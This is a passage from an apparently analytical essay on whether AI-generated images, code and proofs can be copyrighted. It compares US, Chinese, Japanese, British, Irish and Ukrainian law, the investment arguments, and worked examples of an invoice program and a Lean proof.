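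The two sides also disagree about how freely the judge may decide. The Office accepts that courts now interpret statutes for themselves, but asks for deference when it applies settled law to the facts of an application. Battat (2026), in a student note on the case, argues that authorship is a mixed question of law and fact but mostly one of law, so the courts should have the final decision. The Office says that if Allen wins, the judge can at most order it to reconsider his application, not to register the picture.

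A government shutdown delayed the case in October 2025, and it was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). McBrayer had expected a ruling by the end of September, but none appears to have been reported by early December. A ruling might not settle much for current systems, because the Office's lawyers say the case does not concern models released since early 2025, some of which let users edit an image step by step in plain English.

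### What the scholars would protect

Scholars who disagree with the Office defend different rules. In their comment, Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag argue that authorship depends on how detailed the prompt is. This fits the principle that copyright covers expression, since a detailed prompt can contain a good deal of it. But their test does little for a user who writes many short prompts, and it cannot help Allen while his prompts remain secret.

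Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025. He told the judge that this was the first federal court to review the Office's test for works that people make with prompts. He argued that the refusal contradicts the statute and Supreme Court precedent and disregards copyright law's long practice of accommodating new ways to create. A group of professors made a related argument to the Supreme Court in *Thaler*. They called the Office's guidelines unworkable and cited Allen's 600 prompts as an example of creative control that the Office had dismissed, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025). However, it is difficult to tell whether the prompts show control or just persistence without seeing their text.

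In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, a later work on software, Lee (2026) makes a more modest claim that seems easier to defend. Lee starts from the rule that a person can be the author of an original selection and arrangement of elements, even elements that person does not own. Someone who uses prompts to decide how a program divides into modules, or what appears on its screens, would be the author of that arrangement. The copyright would be *thin*, meaning it would stop only near-identical copies. If this proved inadequate, Congress could consider a limited sui generis right, a special right separate from copyright.

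The Office already accepts this reasoning when someone arranges finished pictures by hand, as Kashtanova did in *Zarya of the Dawn*. Lee would extend it to arrangements that people make through prompts. He must still show that the arrangement came from the user, but he avoids much of the difficulty in Allen's claim because he does not need to show that the user wrote the lines or drew the dresses.

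The programmer would probably not qualify for a thin copyright, though one would be enough against the rival who copied the invoice program. In her paragraph she described what the program should do, and the agent decided how to divide it into files and functions. If she had specified the modules and revised them over several days, her company would have a copyright to enforce under Lee's theory. Lee considers this an advantage because it gives businesses a reason to keep employing people to direct the work instead of automating it completely.

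Guadamuz explains that the question has become urgent for software because licences, company valuations, mergers and funding rounds all depend on copyright in code, and AI now writes a large share of it. He sees two possibilities, that a great deal of software has no protection or that the law has to accommodate it, and then suggests a third, that existing law already has the tools. He also points out that the refusals behind the popular belief that AI output has no copyright are all American. The money at stake gives courts and legislators a good reason to decide the question soon, but it is not evidence about who wrote the code. A legislature worried about investment could create a new right without calling anyone an author.

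### Beijing and Tokyo

The clearest court victory for the directing view came in *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used the picture without Li's watermark to illustrate a poem. The court held that the picture was a work and that Li was its author, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

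As the U.S. Copyright Office describes the ruling, the court relied on Li's choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments. These prompts were mostly short phrases in a list, describing things like the woman's hair and the evening light, and many faults to avoid, whereas Allen's figure of 624 counts how often he submitted a prompt. Li then changed his wording and the system's settings as he saw the results, and the judges thought these choices reflected his aesthetic judgement and personality.

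An American examiner would probably say that the phrases in Li's prompts were ideas and that Stable Diffusion drew the woman. The Beijing judges instead reasoned that the intellectual contribution came from Li, because the system had no will and its developers had not chosen this picture. That is a persuasive reason to credit Li rather than the developers, but a less persuasive one for thinking that Li determined the expression, since perhaps nobody did. The judges also wanted to encourage people to create with new tools, and said that each case would depend on its facts.

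Later Chinese claimants have lost for lack of evidence. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because she could not reproduce them or provide records of how she had made them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had no original records of making it. The claimant had re-enacted the process for the case, but the judges held that this could not prove how the picture was originally made.

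Requiring records makes sense under the directing view. A painting usually shows that someone chose its details, but an AI-generated picture may look the same whether its user worked on it for a week or typed one line. If authorship depends on direction, the claimant has to prove the direction with evidence other than the picture. These decisions therefore narrow *Li v. Liu* in practice without contradicting it.

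Japan's official 2024 guidelines turn the same concerns into four factors:

| Factor | Effect on protection |
|---|---|
| Amount and content of the instructions | Detailed instructions that contain creative expression count in the user's favour; long ones that contain only ideas do not |
| Number of attempts | Counts for nothing alone, but can help if the user checks each result and revises the instructions |
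| Selection among the outputs | Choosing one is not enough alone |
| Later additions and corrections by a person | The person can own these if they are creative, but they do not bring the rest under copyright |

The guidelines are not law, and a Japanese court could depart from them. They are also less generous to users than the list of factors alone suggests. The first and last rows are close to the U.S. Copyright Office's position on expressive prompts and human editing. The main difference is in the second row, where revising prompts in response to the results may strengthen a user's claim to authorship. The Office instead compares revision to rolling the dice again. Under the Japanese approach, Allen's 624 attempts could count toward authorship if he showed what he had changed between them and why.

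### Why some claims win

The number of prompts does not explain which claims succeeded. Li won with a list of phrases and a few rounds of adjustment, while Allen has so far failed with hundreds of rounds, and a very long prompt did not help the Munich claimant. Li could point to particular instructions and to changes he made after seeing the results, and he could demonstrate the process to the court. The Munich claimant also had his prompts, but they left the important choices to the system. The designer in Zhangjiagang and the claimant with the cat pendant could not show their process.

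But part of the difference is legal, and better evidence would not remove it. If Li had submitted the same prompts and settings to the U.S. Copyright Office, it would very likely have told him to disclaim the picture. Records are close to essential wherever direction can make someone an author, but they are sufficient only where judges accept that choosing a work's features in words can count as expression.

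A user's own statements can also become evidence. In Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting about their 100% vibe coded* (2026), Lee warns companies that boasting that a program is "100% vibe coded" may undermine any claim to copyright in it. In the invoice programmer's case, even a complete record of what she told the agent would show only one paragraph and no changes.

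## The view that machine-made work can have an owner without a human author

Under British law, the invoice company might not need a record of what its programmer told the agent. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* has a rule for *computer-generated* works, meaning those a computer generates with no human author. Section 9(3) treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The company could concede that the agent wrote every line and still claim copyright, because someone at the company arranged for the agent to write them. The copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation.

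On this third view, somebody should own machine-made work even if nobody wrote it. The usual reason is to encourage investment. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that Lord Young, the trade secretary in 1988, said the aim was to let people invest in AI systems "with confidence". Ministers were then thinking of work such as weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems.

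### Who makes the arrangements

The main British judgment on section 9(3) is *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006). Nova, which made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money, sued the makers of two rival games. Nova's designer, David Jones, had drawn the table, balls and cue as separate images and written a program that combined them into the frames on the screen. Kitchin, the High Court judge, had to decide who was the author of those frames.

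Kitchin held that either Jones or his program had created the frames. If it was the program, Jones was still the author under section 9(3), because he had devised the look of each element and the rules for combining them, and had written the program. The player affected the frames by turning a knob to move the cue and timing a button press to set the strength of the shot, but contributed no artistic skill or labour and made none of the arrangements. "All he has done is to play the game", Kitchin wrote. Nova lost the case on other grounds.

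In *Nova*, Jones designed the output and wrote the software that generated it, so nobody else had a serious claim. With a coding agent, several parties do the equivalent of Jones's work, and the case gives little guidance on how to choose between them.

The maker of the AI model, like Jones, built the software that generates the work. However, Jones had decided what any frame could contain, down to the stored images of the cue at different angles. The model's maker knew nothing about this company's invoices and arranged nothing for this program in particular. It may not want the copyright either. OpenAI told the UK Government that it does not claim copyright in what its systems generate.

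The programmer has a better claim, because she wanted a program and set the agent to work to get one. The model's maker could compare her to the player, who also gave instructions to someone else's software, but the player wanted a game and the frames were incidental to it. The UK Government says that when a general-purpose system responds to a prompt, the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt. No court appears to have tested this reading on a coding agent.

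Her employer can claim the copyright in two ways. A company is a legal person, so it could argue that it made the arrangements itself by assigning the task, paying for the agent and giving it access to the invoices. Or it could accept that she is the author and rely on the ordinary British rule that an employer is the first owner of literary works, including programs, that employees make in the course of their jobs. The second argument has a small weakness, because it is odd to say that an employee "made" a work that by definition has no human author, but a court would probably not accept this as a defence for the rival.

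The choice matters more for a freelancer, who would normally keep the copyright in a program she wrote herself unless she assigned it in writing. If she runs an agent on the client's account and with the client's data, the client can argue that it made the arrangements. A contract that specifies who owns the output would avoid the dispute.

Section 9(3) also covers a case that the directing view handles badly. Suppose the company leaves an agent running that reads the error reports each night and repairs the code, without anyone writing a prompt. The section applies because somebody set the agent up, even though nobody directs the wording of any particular repair.

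### How a work without an author can be original

Section 9(3) supplies an author, but the work must also be original. British courts now use a test from EU law, under which a work must be its author's own intellectual creation and show a personal touch. If the person who made the arrangements also made creative choices that show in the program, that person is a human author and the program is not computer-generated. If nobody made such choices, the program does not seem to be original. Goold (2021) asks in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* how the section fits with the originality requirement at all.

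The problem was smaller in 1988, when English courts looked mainly for skill, labour and judgement. Someone who had worked hard to set up a weather-mapping system could at least point to that effort. The UK Government thinks a court is unlikely to hold that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But the Government admits that nobody knows what an original work by a machine would be.

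To give the section effect, a court could ask whether the program would have been original if a person had written it. The 3,000 lines would very likely pass that test. The court could instead require only that the agent had not copied the program from somewhere else. That test would be simpler, but it would set a lower standard for machines than for people. A routine dictated completely by technical constraints would count as original if an agent wrote it but not if a programmer did. The first test therefore seems better, although the court would have to look for an author's personal touch in a program that no person wrote.

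Some respondents to the government's consultation suggested giving up the idea of authorship for machine-made work. British law already protects sound recordings without requiring originality, so a recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as a recording of a band. A similar right in generated code would cover the code as recorded. A company that owned the right could use it against a rival that sold copies of the source code, but probably not against one that wrote a new program with the same structure.

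Ireland has the same rule in section 21(f) of its Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000. Copyright in a computer-generated work there expires 70 years after the work is first lawfully made available to the public, according to the text on legalguide.ie's *Intellectual Property*. On that wording, the 70 years would never start for a program that a company only used internally.

The Irish rule is harder to defend than the British one because Ireland is still in the European Union, so its courts must apply the European originality test, which a British court could loosen for machine-made work. After the Munich ruling on the three logos, the lawyer Barry Scannell pointed out that no court had ever tested section 21(f), and said that it "sits uncomfortably" beside the European standard (*Ireland at odds with EU on copyright and AI*, Irish Legal News). *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (McLoughlin,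 Bourke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Irish practitioners nevertheless generally assume that the person who made the arrangements would count as the author. The first Irish judge to face the question could well refer it to the European Court of Justice.

India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, and courts there have hardly tested them either.

### Where the British review stands

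The British government consulted in 2021 on whether to abolish the rule, and kept it because it could not tell whether removal would help or harm innovation. In December 2024 it consulted again, and said it would prefer to abolish the rule unless respondents produced enough evidence of its benefits.

Fewer than half of the 11,520 respondents answered these questions. In the online survey, 78 percent of those who did opposed keeping the protection. This is weak evidence of wider public opinion, because most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many used template letters. A smaller group answered a question about the effect on their own organisation, and 41 percent of them expected removal to harm it. Their most common comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better.

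In its report of 18 March 2026, the UK government found minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection. It proposed removing the protection if no evidence of its value emerges, and said it would keep monitoring its use. Works that people make with AI help would stay protected, as would AI-generated sound recordings and films. The government expected the change to affect text and images that AI makes alone. Code is legally a kind of text, so the invoice program would lose this protection too.

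The government has not asked Parliament to act on the proposal. Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* says that on 15 May 2026 the government told a House of Lords committee it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation. Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI* says this answer largely repeated the March report. The House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) is a letter of 13 October in which the committee chair, Caroline Dinenage, asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. None of her six questions concerned computer-generated works. The government therefore seems to favour removing section 9(3) but not to treat it as a priority, and the section appears to be still in force in early December 2026.

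### Ukraine's separate right

Ukraine avoided the originality problem by creating a separate (sui generis) right in a copyright law that its parliament adopted in December 2022. Article 33 (in English on WIPO Lex, a database of intellectual property laws) covers a "non-original object generated by a computer program". The object must differ from existing similar objects, and the program must have formed it without a person's direct participation. The article excludes works that people create using computer technology, which ordinary copyright covers.

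The right arises automatically when a program generates the object and expires 25 years after the start of the following year. The holder gets economic rights modelled on copyright but no moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

Article 33 gives the right to people who own or may license the generating program. It lists the program's authors, their heirs, anyone who has acquired the rights in the program, and its lawful users. In the invoice example, the list includes both the agent's maker and the programmer's company, and the article does not rank them. They can settle the matter by contract, so the maker's terms of service may decide who owns the generated program.

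It is also unclear how much a user can contribute before copyright applies instead of this right. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, includes prompting among the creative contributions that can earn ordinary copyright in Ukraine, if the contribution is substantial. A single paragraph about invoices is probably not substantial, but the rival could still argue that writing it was direct participation, in which case the company would have neither right. The better answer is that she took part in requesting the program, not in forming it, but the wording is open to dispute.

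Another condition, which may cause more trouble, is that the holder gets the right only by respecting the copyright in any work used to generate the object. This clearly covers a photograph that a user uploads. If it also covers the material that developers used to train a model, a defendant could challenge the right in almost anything a current AI system makes.

The Ukrainian office has registered books that combine human writing with AI-generated pictures, including a children's book and a poetry book, according to The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024). People are using the system, but these registrations don't show how a court would apply it to a disputed program.

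In *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, Mayidanyk argued that only the protection of substantial investment could justify the right proposed in the draft law, and that the draft was unclear about what investment counted. The final article does not mention investment, so a picture made in ten seconds at no cost gets the same 25 years of protection as a program that was very expensive to make.

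### The argument from investment

The best case for such a right involves output that is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Suppose a company spends £200,000 on a program, which covers computing for the agents, failed attempts, and people to test the result. Twenty customers would pay £15,000 each, or £300,000 in total. A rival then copies the program for almost nothing and takes half the customers. The company receives £150,000 and loses £50,000. If it had foreseen this, it would not have started, and the customers would have no program.

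CONTU used much the same reasoning in 1978 to justify copyright in software. That reasoning does not depend on who wrote the code. It also does not require calling a machine an author, since Congress could create a special right outside copyright, as it has for the layout of computer chips and the design of boat hulls. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the U.S. Copyright Office that without certainty about protection, works made with AI tools would be less viable commercially and fewer people would adopt the tools.

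Opponents reply that AI developers already have enough incentives. They can patent their inventions, they own the copyright in their software, they can keep their methods secret, and whoever is first to market has a head start. This is a good answer to a developer that wants to own its customers' output, because customers pay for the system anyway, but it is less convincing for a company that buys access to an agent to sell what the agent writes. That company may also have a head start, but it will be short if a rival can copy the program in minutes.

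The other common reply is that the output costs very little to make. If an agent can write the invoice program for £20, a rival who copies it saves only £20, and the company hardly needs a law against that. For this reason, the UK Government doubts that there is any market failure to correct. This argument defeats a right in all AI output, such as Ukraine's, but not a right limited to output that cost a great deal, like the £200,000 program. Some British respondents suggested cutting the term to between two and ten years, which would at least bring the reward closer to the effort.

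Even a narrow right might not protect what matters to its owner. If it covered only the code as written, a rival could ask another agent for a new program that does the same job. Extending the right to what the program does would amount to granting a patent without an examination. The problem is worse for proofs, because a company that spends a million pounds finding one has paid for the argument, not the wording.

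The U.S. Copyright Office considered these arguments in January 2025 and found no case for new rights. It accepted that Congress could create a right separate from copyright, but it was not convinced that anyone needed the incentive, given how fast developers were building AI systems and people were adopting them. It also opposed new rights because it worried that easily produced AI material would crowd out human authors. Most of the commenters who discussed a special right opposed it. The Office added that the rights in chips and boat hulls had been used too little to be much of a guide for AI.

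Some commenters had warned that creative industries would move to countries with stronger protection. The Office answered that no clear gap between countries had yet appeared, and that American principles would apply regardless. Others wanted a statute for certainty. The Office doubted that one would provide it, because whether a work can be copyrighted depends on how it was made.

The worry about crowding out applies much better to songs and novels than to software. A business that needs to catch duplicate invoices loses nothing by having more programs to choose from, whether people or machines wrote them. A more relevant objection for code is that many people ask the same few models for the same things and get similar programs. If each of them held a right for 25 or 50 years, they could spend a lot of money arguing over who copied whom.

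### Whether doubtful protection reduces investment

Researchers could test the investment argument by measuring whether companies spend less on software when they are unsure of owning it, but no study appears to have done so directly. The available figures measure how much code AI writes, and Guadamuz collects several from the companies themselves. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in 2024. Microsoft's chief executive put the share in its repositories at 20 to 30 percent in early 2025, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has claimed roughly 80 percent for his company.

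So uncertainty about copyright has not stopped large companies from relying on AI-written code. This is evidence against the prediction that they would avoid the tools, but it is weaker evidence about investment. The savings from AI may be larger than the losses from copying. These companies also run much of their software on their own servers, where customers use it without receiving the source code. A small company that sells copies of a program is more exposed to copying, and the figures do not include such companies.

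Comparing countries does not settle the matter either. The UK Government notes that the United States and China both attract more AI investment than Britain, though neither has a rule like section 9(3). But those countries differ from Britain in many other ways, such as market size, and investment in building AI is not the same as investment in the programs people make with it. Britain has also not been a fair test of what secure protection would do, because companies there cannot be sure that section 9(3) would hold up in court. Several respondents to the consultation gave figures for the economic effects, but the government found these often speculative.

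## How the tests for images and prose apply to code and proofs

Outside the few countries with a rule like section 9(3), a claim to AI-generated work depends on whether a person's instructions determined its expression. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks prompts alone do not determine it, at least with the systems of early 2025, while the Beijing Internet Court accepted in *Li v. Liu* that they can. Both relied mainly on pictures. Dreyfus points out that no court has yet ruled on software that an AI system wrote entirely, and that the available decisions concern images, logos and lyrics. A lawyer for the invoice company would have to argue by analogy, and only some of the differences between code and pictures would help the company.

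### How the four media differ

A user who asks an AI system for a picture writes words and gets an image. Several commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that moving from one medium to another takes interpretation, which the AI system does. Universal Music cited a music generator's guide, which says that text prompts "cannot fully define" a piece of music. When a user asks for prose, the prompt and the output are in the same medium. A user can paste in a first-person story and ask for it in the third person, and most of the author's expression will remain. Similarly, if a programmer pastes in a Python function and asks for it in Java, the result will probably keep her comments, the names she chose and the order of her steps.

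Writing a prompt in the same medium as the output does not make a user the author if she only describes what she wants. In the Allen case, the U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a prompt for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The system decides the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. A paragraph asking for code to handle duplicate invoices leaves just as much for the system to decide.

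The same brief includes a Midjourney prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", that produced twelve green pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes, all of them acceptable. Twelve versions of the invoice program could also differ, but one that compares the wrong dates is broken, and one that compares every pair of invoices is slow. Proofs can vary even less, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Logic and the company's accounting data narrow the range of acceptable outputs, and filtration removes whatever they dictate. This weakens the argument that a narrow range helps the user because her request comes closer to settling the result.

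Generated code is easier to edit than generated pictures. A programmer who dislikes an error message can retype it, whereas a user who dislikes the eyes in a generated picture of an owl has to paint new ones or prompt again. The Copyright Office mentions ChatGPT's "canvas", which lets users edit a document or code directly, or highlight a passage for the system to work on. Programmers therefore have many chances to become authors by revising, but those who accept code without reading it don't gain authorship this way.

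The table gives a rough comparison.

| Feature | Images | Prose | Code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and output share a medium | Only if the user supplies a picture | Yes | Partly, since users usually write English but can supply code | Partly, since users may write an informal outline or Lean |
| Outputs that satisfy a typical instruction | Countless | Countless | Many that work, fewer that work well | Many wordings, but fewer arguments |
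| How far correctness constrains form | Hardly at all | Little in fiction, more in a manual | A good deal | Most of all |
| User can read and edit the parts | Can see them, but editing takes skill or another prompt | Yes | Yes, with training | Yes, with training, though a formal proof needs no reader |
| Left after filtration | Most of it | Most of a story, less of a report | A minority | Little besides explanation and some names |

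### The specification dilemma

Suppose the programmer asks the agent, in one sentence, to flag any two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount within 45 days. The agent might reply with something like the twelve-line function that begins with a comment about tired suppliers. She chose the rule, which is an idea, and the agent chose everything else.

She tries again with a more detailed prompt, telling the agent to sort the invoices by date, go through them once, store the latest invoice for each supplier and amount in a dictionary, and compare each new invoice with the stored one. If she ran this prompt twenty times, she would probably get twenty functions with nearly the same structure, and she could fairly say that she had determined that structure. But each detail she added is a step in a method, and copyright does not cover methods. Only the comment and perhaps a few names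 would survive filtration, and her prompt did not mention them.

She could also dictate the comment and the names. The function would then contain her expression, but only because she had written it, and the agent would do little more than the printer did in *Andrien*. Her prompt would be about as long as the function.

The company has a problem whether its specification is loose or exact. A loose one leaves the expression to the agent, while one that is exact about what the code does mostly fixes parts that nobody can own. The problem is smaller for pictures. A user who specifies that the cat is a grey Persian facing left, with its tail round a teapot, settles details that no function requires, and if she settles enough of them she may have a case for authorship.

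The company's evidence would run into the same difficulty. To show that the code does not merge with its idea, the company has to show that other programs could do the same job. This is now easy because, as *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes, models can quickly produce many implementations of one specification. But if the company generates twenty alternatives from the programmer's specification, the rival will use them to argue that the specification did not determine the version the company sells.

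The company would do better to generate twenty programs from the program's purpose alone and twenty from her full specification. The first twenty should vary widely, while the second twenty should all share certain features, which are the ones she determined. The company could then focus its argument on those features, though it would still have to show that some of them are expression and not method.

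The dilemma doesn't cover every case, because a specification can also settle matters that are neither functional nor about wording. The person writing it might decide the order in which a report presents its findings, or choose one of several equally good ways to group forty functions. There are many such choices in a long program but almost none in a twelve-line function.

### How much generated code varies

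Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, measured how far a prompt determines the code a model writes. They gave GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming problems five times and compared the answers. They found the longest sequence of words that appeared in the same order in both programs, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the length of one program. This overlap in wording averaged between 0.22 and 0.42, depending on the set of problems. The programs were more alike in grammatical structure, averaging between 0.41 and 0.62 on one measure. Setting the model's randomness to zero raised the overlap in wording on one set from 0.22 to 0.61, so the programs were still not identical.

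The Copyright Office cites this study to show that identical prompts can give different outputs, but the results are dated. The generated programs passed only 16 to 63 percent of their tests on average, so some of the variation came from different mistakes, and current models make far fewer mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that code tended to be less similar when the problem description was longer. This is weak evidence against the view that a detailed enough prompt makes its writer an author, because a long description of a contest problem usually reflects a complicated task rather than instructions on how to write the code.

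Work on newer models suggests that they vary less than people in their choice of method. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems and compared them with human solutions, about 25 for a typical problem. Their diversity score estimates how many distinct algorithms a set of programs contains. The human solutions scored 14.27, while those of the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84. The best prompting strategy raised model diversity to about 70 percent of the human level. Pooling solutions from all 24 models increased diversity less than prompting a single model well, because the models tended to use the approach most popular among people.

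The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since it sets one model against many programmers, each of whom may know only one way to solve the problem. The score also depends on an automated similarity measure that agreed only moderately with a panel of AI judges, but the gap is large.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the structure of programs. In C++, two programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models. Using the same prompt made programs only marginally more alike than using different prompts. On this evidence, changing the model affects a program's structure more than rewording the prompt does. That weakens a user's claim to authorship, because choosing a model is much like choosing which programmer to hire.

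Uniform outputs do not show that the user controlled them, even if varying outputs show a lack of control, as the Copyright Office argues. If a thousand people ask for an invoice checker and all get much the same program, none of them determined its form. Control depends on whether the output changes when the user changes her instructions, and in which respects. Jangra and Muresan report that models can follow a strategy when a prompt names it, so users can control the algorithm. But an algorithm is an idea, and copyright does not protect ideas.

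These figures all come from small, self-contained tasks. No study appears to have measured how much an agent's output varies over a program of several thousand lines, where the division into modules matters more and one early decision can affect hundreds of later lines. Output probably varies more at that length, which would make it harder to credit the whole program to a one-paragraph prompt.

### Architecture, interfaces and names

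Many lawyers advise companies to rely on the decisions that programmers still make when an agent writes the code. In *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026), the copyright lawyer Marsha Gentner compares such a programmer to a photographer, whose camera does the actual work. The comparison is only partly convincing because the agent still has to decide what goes in each module the programmer has chosen, whereas a camera makes no further choices once the photographer has chosen the angle, the light and the moment.

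Architecture is still the most promising of these decisions as a basis for copyright. Lee's theory would give the person who arranged the modules a thin copyright, and the lawyer Michael Justus makes a similar argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026). Justus suggests that a person may qualify by choosing numerous blocks of generated code and creatively ordering, grouping and connecting them, even without writing any code. A standard architecture may not qualify, though, which would exclude many business programs, since good engineers usually prefer a standard one when it is available.

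Cases on commissioned work are another obstacle. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, the customer's representative, who knew no programming language, told the programmers how the software should sort data, but this did not make her an author. A programmer who lays out twelve modules and the connections between them has done considerably more, but a court could still call her layout a description of what the software should do.

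Interfaces are easier to attribute to a human author because people often write them by hand. But other code has to use an interface exactly as written, and copyright may give its owner little protection. The Supreme Court, for example, held that Google's copying of Java's declaring code was fair use. Human authorship is therefore of limited value to a company if it covers only the interface, which rivals have the best reason to copy.

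The programmer is most likely to choose the names that the rest of the system relies on, such as those of files, commands and shared functions, but these are the hardest to protect by copyright. The agent usually chooses the local names inside each function, where there is the most freedom to choose.

Duan's proposed test would make this mismatch worse because it covers only material that does not affect how the program runs. It would protect roughly what people now leave to the agent and exclude what they still decide, including the arrangement of data structures. A programmer who wanted a copyright under this test would have more reason to rewrite the comments than to design the system, even though design is a better use of her time.

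### A program of 4,000 lines

Suppose the invoice programmer takes more trouble over the next version. She writes a 300-line specification in English that divides the program into twelve modules and explains how they fit together. She also writes 200 lines of interface code, which define the functions that the modules use to call each other. The agent writes another 3,800 lines. She reads these, replaces 400 with her own and accepts the other 3,400. The finished program has 4,000 lines, not counting the specification, and she has kept a record of every change.

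Before filtration, the three routes to authorship that the U.S. Copyright Office recognises give these results:

- **Expressive input.** The 200 lines of interface code are hers, because she wrote them and they appear in the program. The specification is also hers as a text, but only passages that reappear in the program, such as the wording of an error message, give her any claim there.
- **Modification.** The 400 replacement lines are hers if they are creative enough. Had she only changed one name in each line, she would own very little of them.
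- **Arrangement.** She may own the way the program combines her code with the agent's, and perhaps its division into modules. This would not give her the 3,400 lines themselves.

She worked longest on the specification, but it gives the program the least protection because a copyright in prompts does not cover the output. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) also argues this. The rival cannot sell copies of her specification, but selling the program does not normally involve copying the specification.

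The next step is filtration. This example assumes, for illustration, that one line in four survives it, whoever wrote the line. If she had written the whole program, 1,000 lines would survive. Of the 600 she wrote, 150 survive, and that may be too high, since interface code is more functional than most. The company would therefore have lost protection for 3,000 lines through filtration in any case, and it loses another 850 by using the agent. Courts do not count lines like this, but the example shows how the two losses add up.

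In the United States, then, the company has a copyright in about 150 scattered lines and possibly a thin one in the arrangement. If the rival sells an exact copy of the program, the company has a reasonable claim, though not a certain one, because under *Altai* the copied expression must also matter to the program as a whole. The rival could avoid most of the risk by deleting the 600 human-written lines, having an agent replace them and regrouping the modules, since the remaining 3,400 lines are free to use.

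A European court would ask the company to identify free and creative choices in those 600 lines, so fewer than 150 might be protected. Bug fixes would contribute almost nothing. But Dreyfus reads the EU's Software Directive as covering functional specifications and architectures if they reflect genuine creative work. The company could argue that the program embodies the architecture in the specification, so anyone who copies the program also copies the architecture. This argument seems stronger in Europe than in the United States, but it covers only the creative part of the design, not the program's functions.

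If other courts follow the Munich judgment in requiring human creativity to dominate the output, the programmer would probably have no claim to the 3,400 lines, since her specification did not determine most of them. She should still have a claim to the lines she typed, because under *Infopaq* even a short extract can qualify for protection.

In Britain, her own lines have to pass the same basic test, which the Court of Appeal confirmed in *THJ v Sheridan*. The company could also claim copyright in the agent's lines under section 9(3), and if that claim succeeded, it would cover the missing 850 lines. But the law firm Baker McKenzie warns that when an agent chooses the design, it may be unclear who made the necessary arrangements.

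Unlike the first invoice program, this one, taken as a whole, has a human author, and section 9(3) applies only to works without one. A strict court might therefore hold that the section does not apply and that the 3,400 lines have no protection. The company would then lose its claim to those lines because the programmer wrote some of the others. A court could avoid this odd result, and would have good reason to, by treating the modules that the agent wrote alone as separate works.

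China may offer the company its best chance of owning more than the human-written lines without relying on a special statute. The Beijing Internet Court recognized Li as the author of a whole picture because of his prompts and later adjustments, and the programmer has a longer text, more revisions and complete records. But the judges looked for aesthetic choices and personal expression, which are easier to find in a portrait than in an accounting program. Her specification would also have to show creative choices, not just list functions. A draft AI law by Chinese scholars, which the Copyright Office describes, would tie protection to how much the user contributed to the final presentation of the content. That wording might again limit her claim to the 600 lines.

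| Test | The 600 human lines | The 3,400 accepted lines | The arrangement of modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected after filtration | Unprotected | Perhaps a thin copyright |
| European Union | Protected where the choices were free and personal | Probably unprotected | Protected if the design was creative, though untested for AI-written code |
| United Kingdom | Much as in the EU | Perhaps protected under section 9(3) | Much as in the EU |
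| China | Protected if original | Possibly protected, with records of creative direction | Possibly protected |

### A proof with a human outline

Suppose a mathematician finds the strategy for a proof and leaves the details to an AI system. She writes two pages explaining the idea, then a 60-line Lean skeleton that states five lemmas and the theorem, with a placeholder for each proof. The system replaces the placeholders with 1,740 lines, and Lean accepts the result.

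Her skeleton is still there word for word, so it is clearly an expressive input, but little of it survives filtration. The lemmas are mathematical statements, logic largely fixes their order, and the strategy that connects them is an idea. In the United States she would own the copyright in the wording of her two pages, any comments in the skeleton, and possibly a few names, but not in the 1,740 lines. The arrangement of five interdependent lemmas is unlikely to qualify either.

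European law should give much the same result, since her personality shows in the explanation and hardly at all in the formal statements. In Britain, section 9(3) might cover the generated lines if a court found them original and treated them as a separate work. Copyright would then stop others from reprinting the lines but not from using the argument. A Chinese court could give her credit for directing the system, but she would have to show that her direction shaped the wording of the proof as well as its mathematics.

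Rewriting a generated proof does less for a mathematician's copyright claim than rewriting generated code does for a programmer's. If she replaces 200 of the generated lines with a shorter argument, most of what she has added is a better idea, which copyright doesn't protect. She would gain more protection by writing a page of explanation in her own words, even if it contained no new mathematics.

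## Whether proving and programming are creation or discovery

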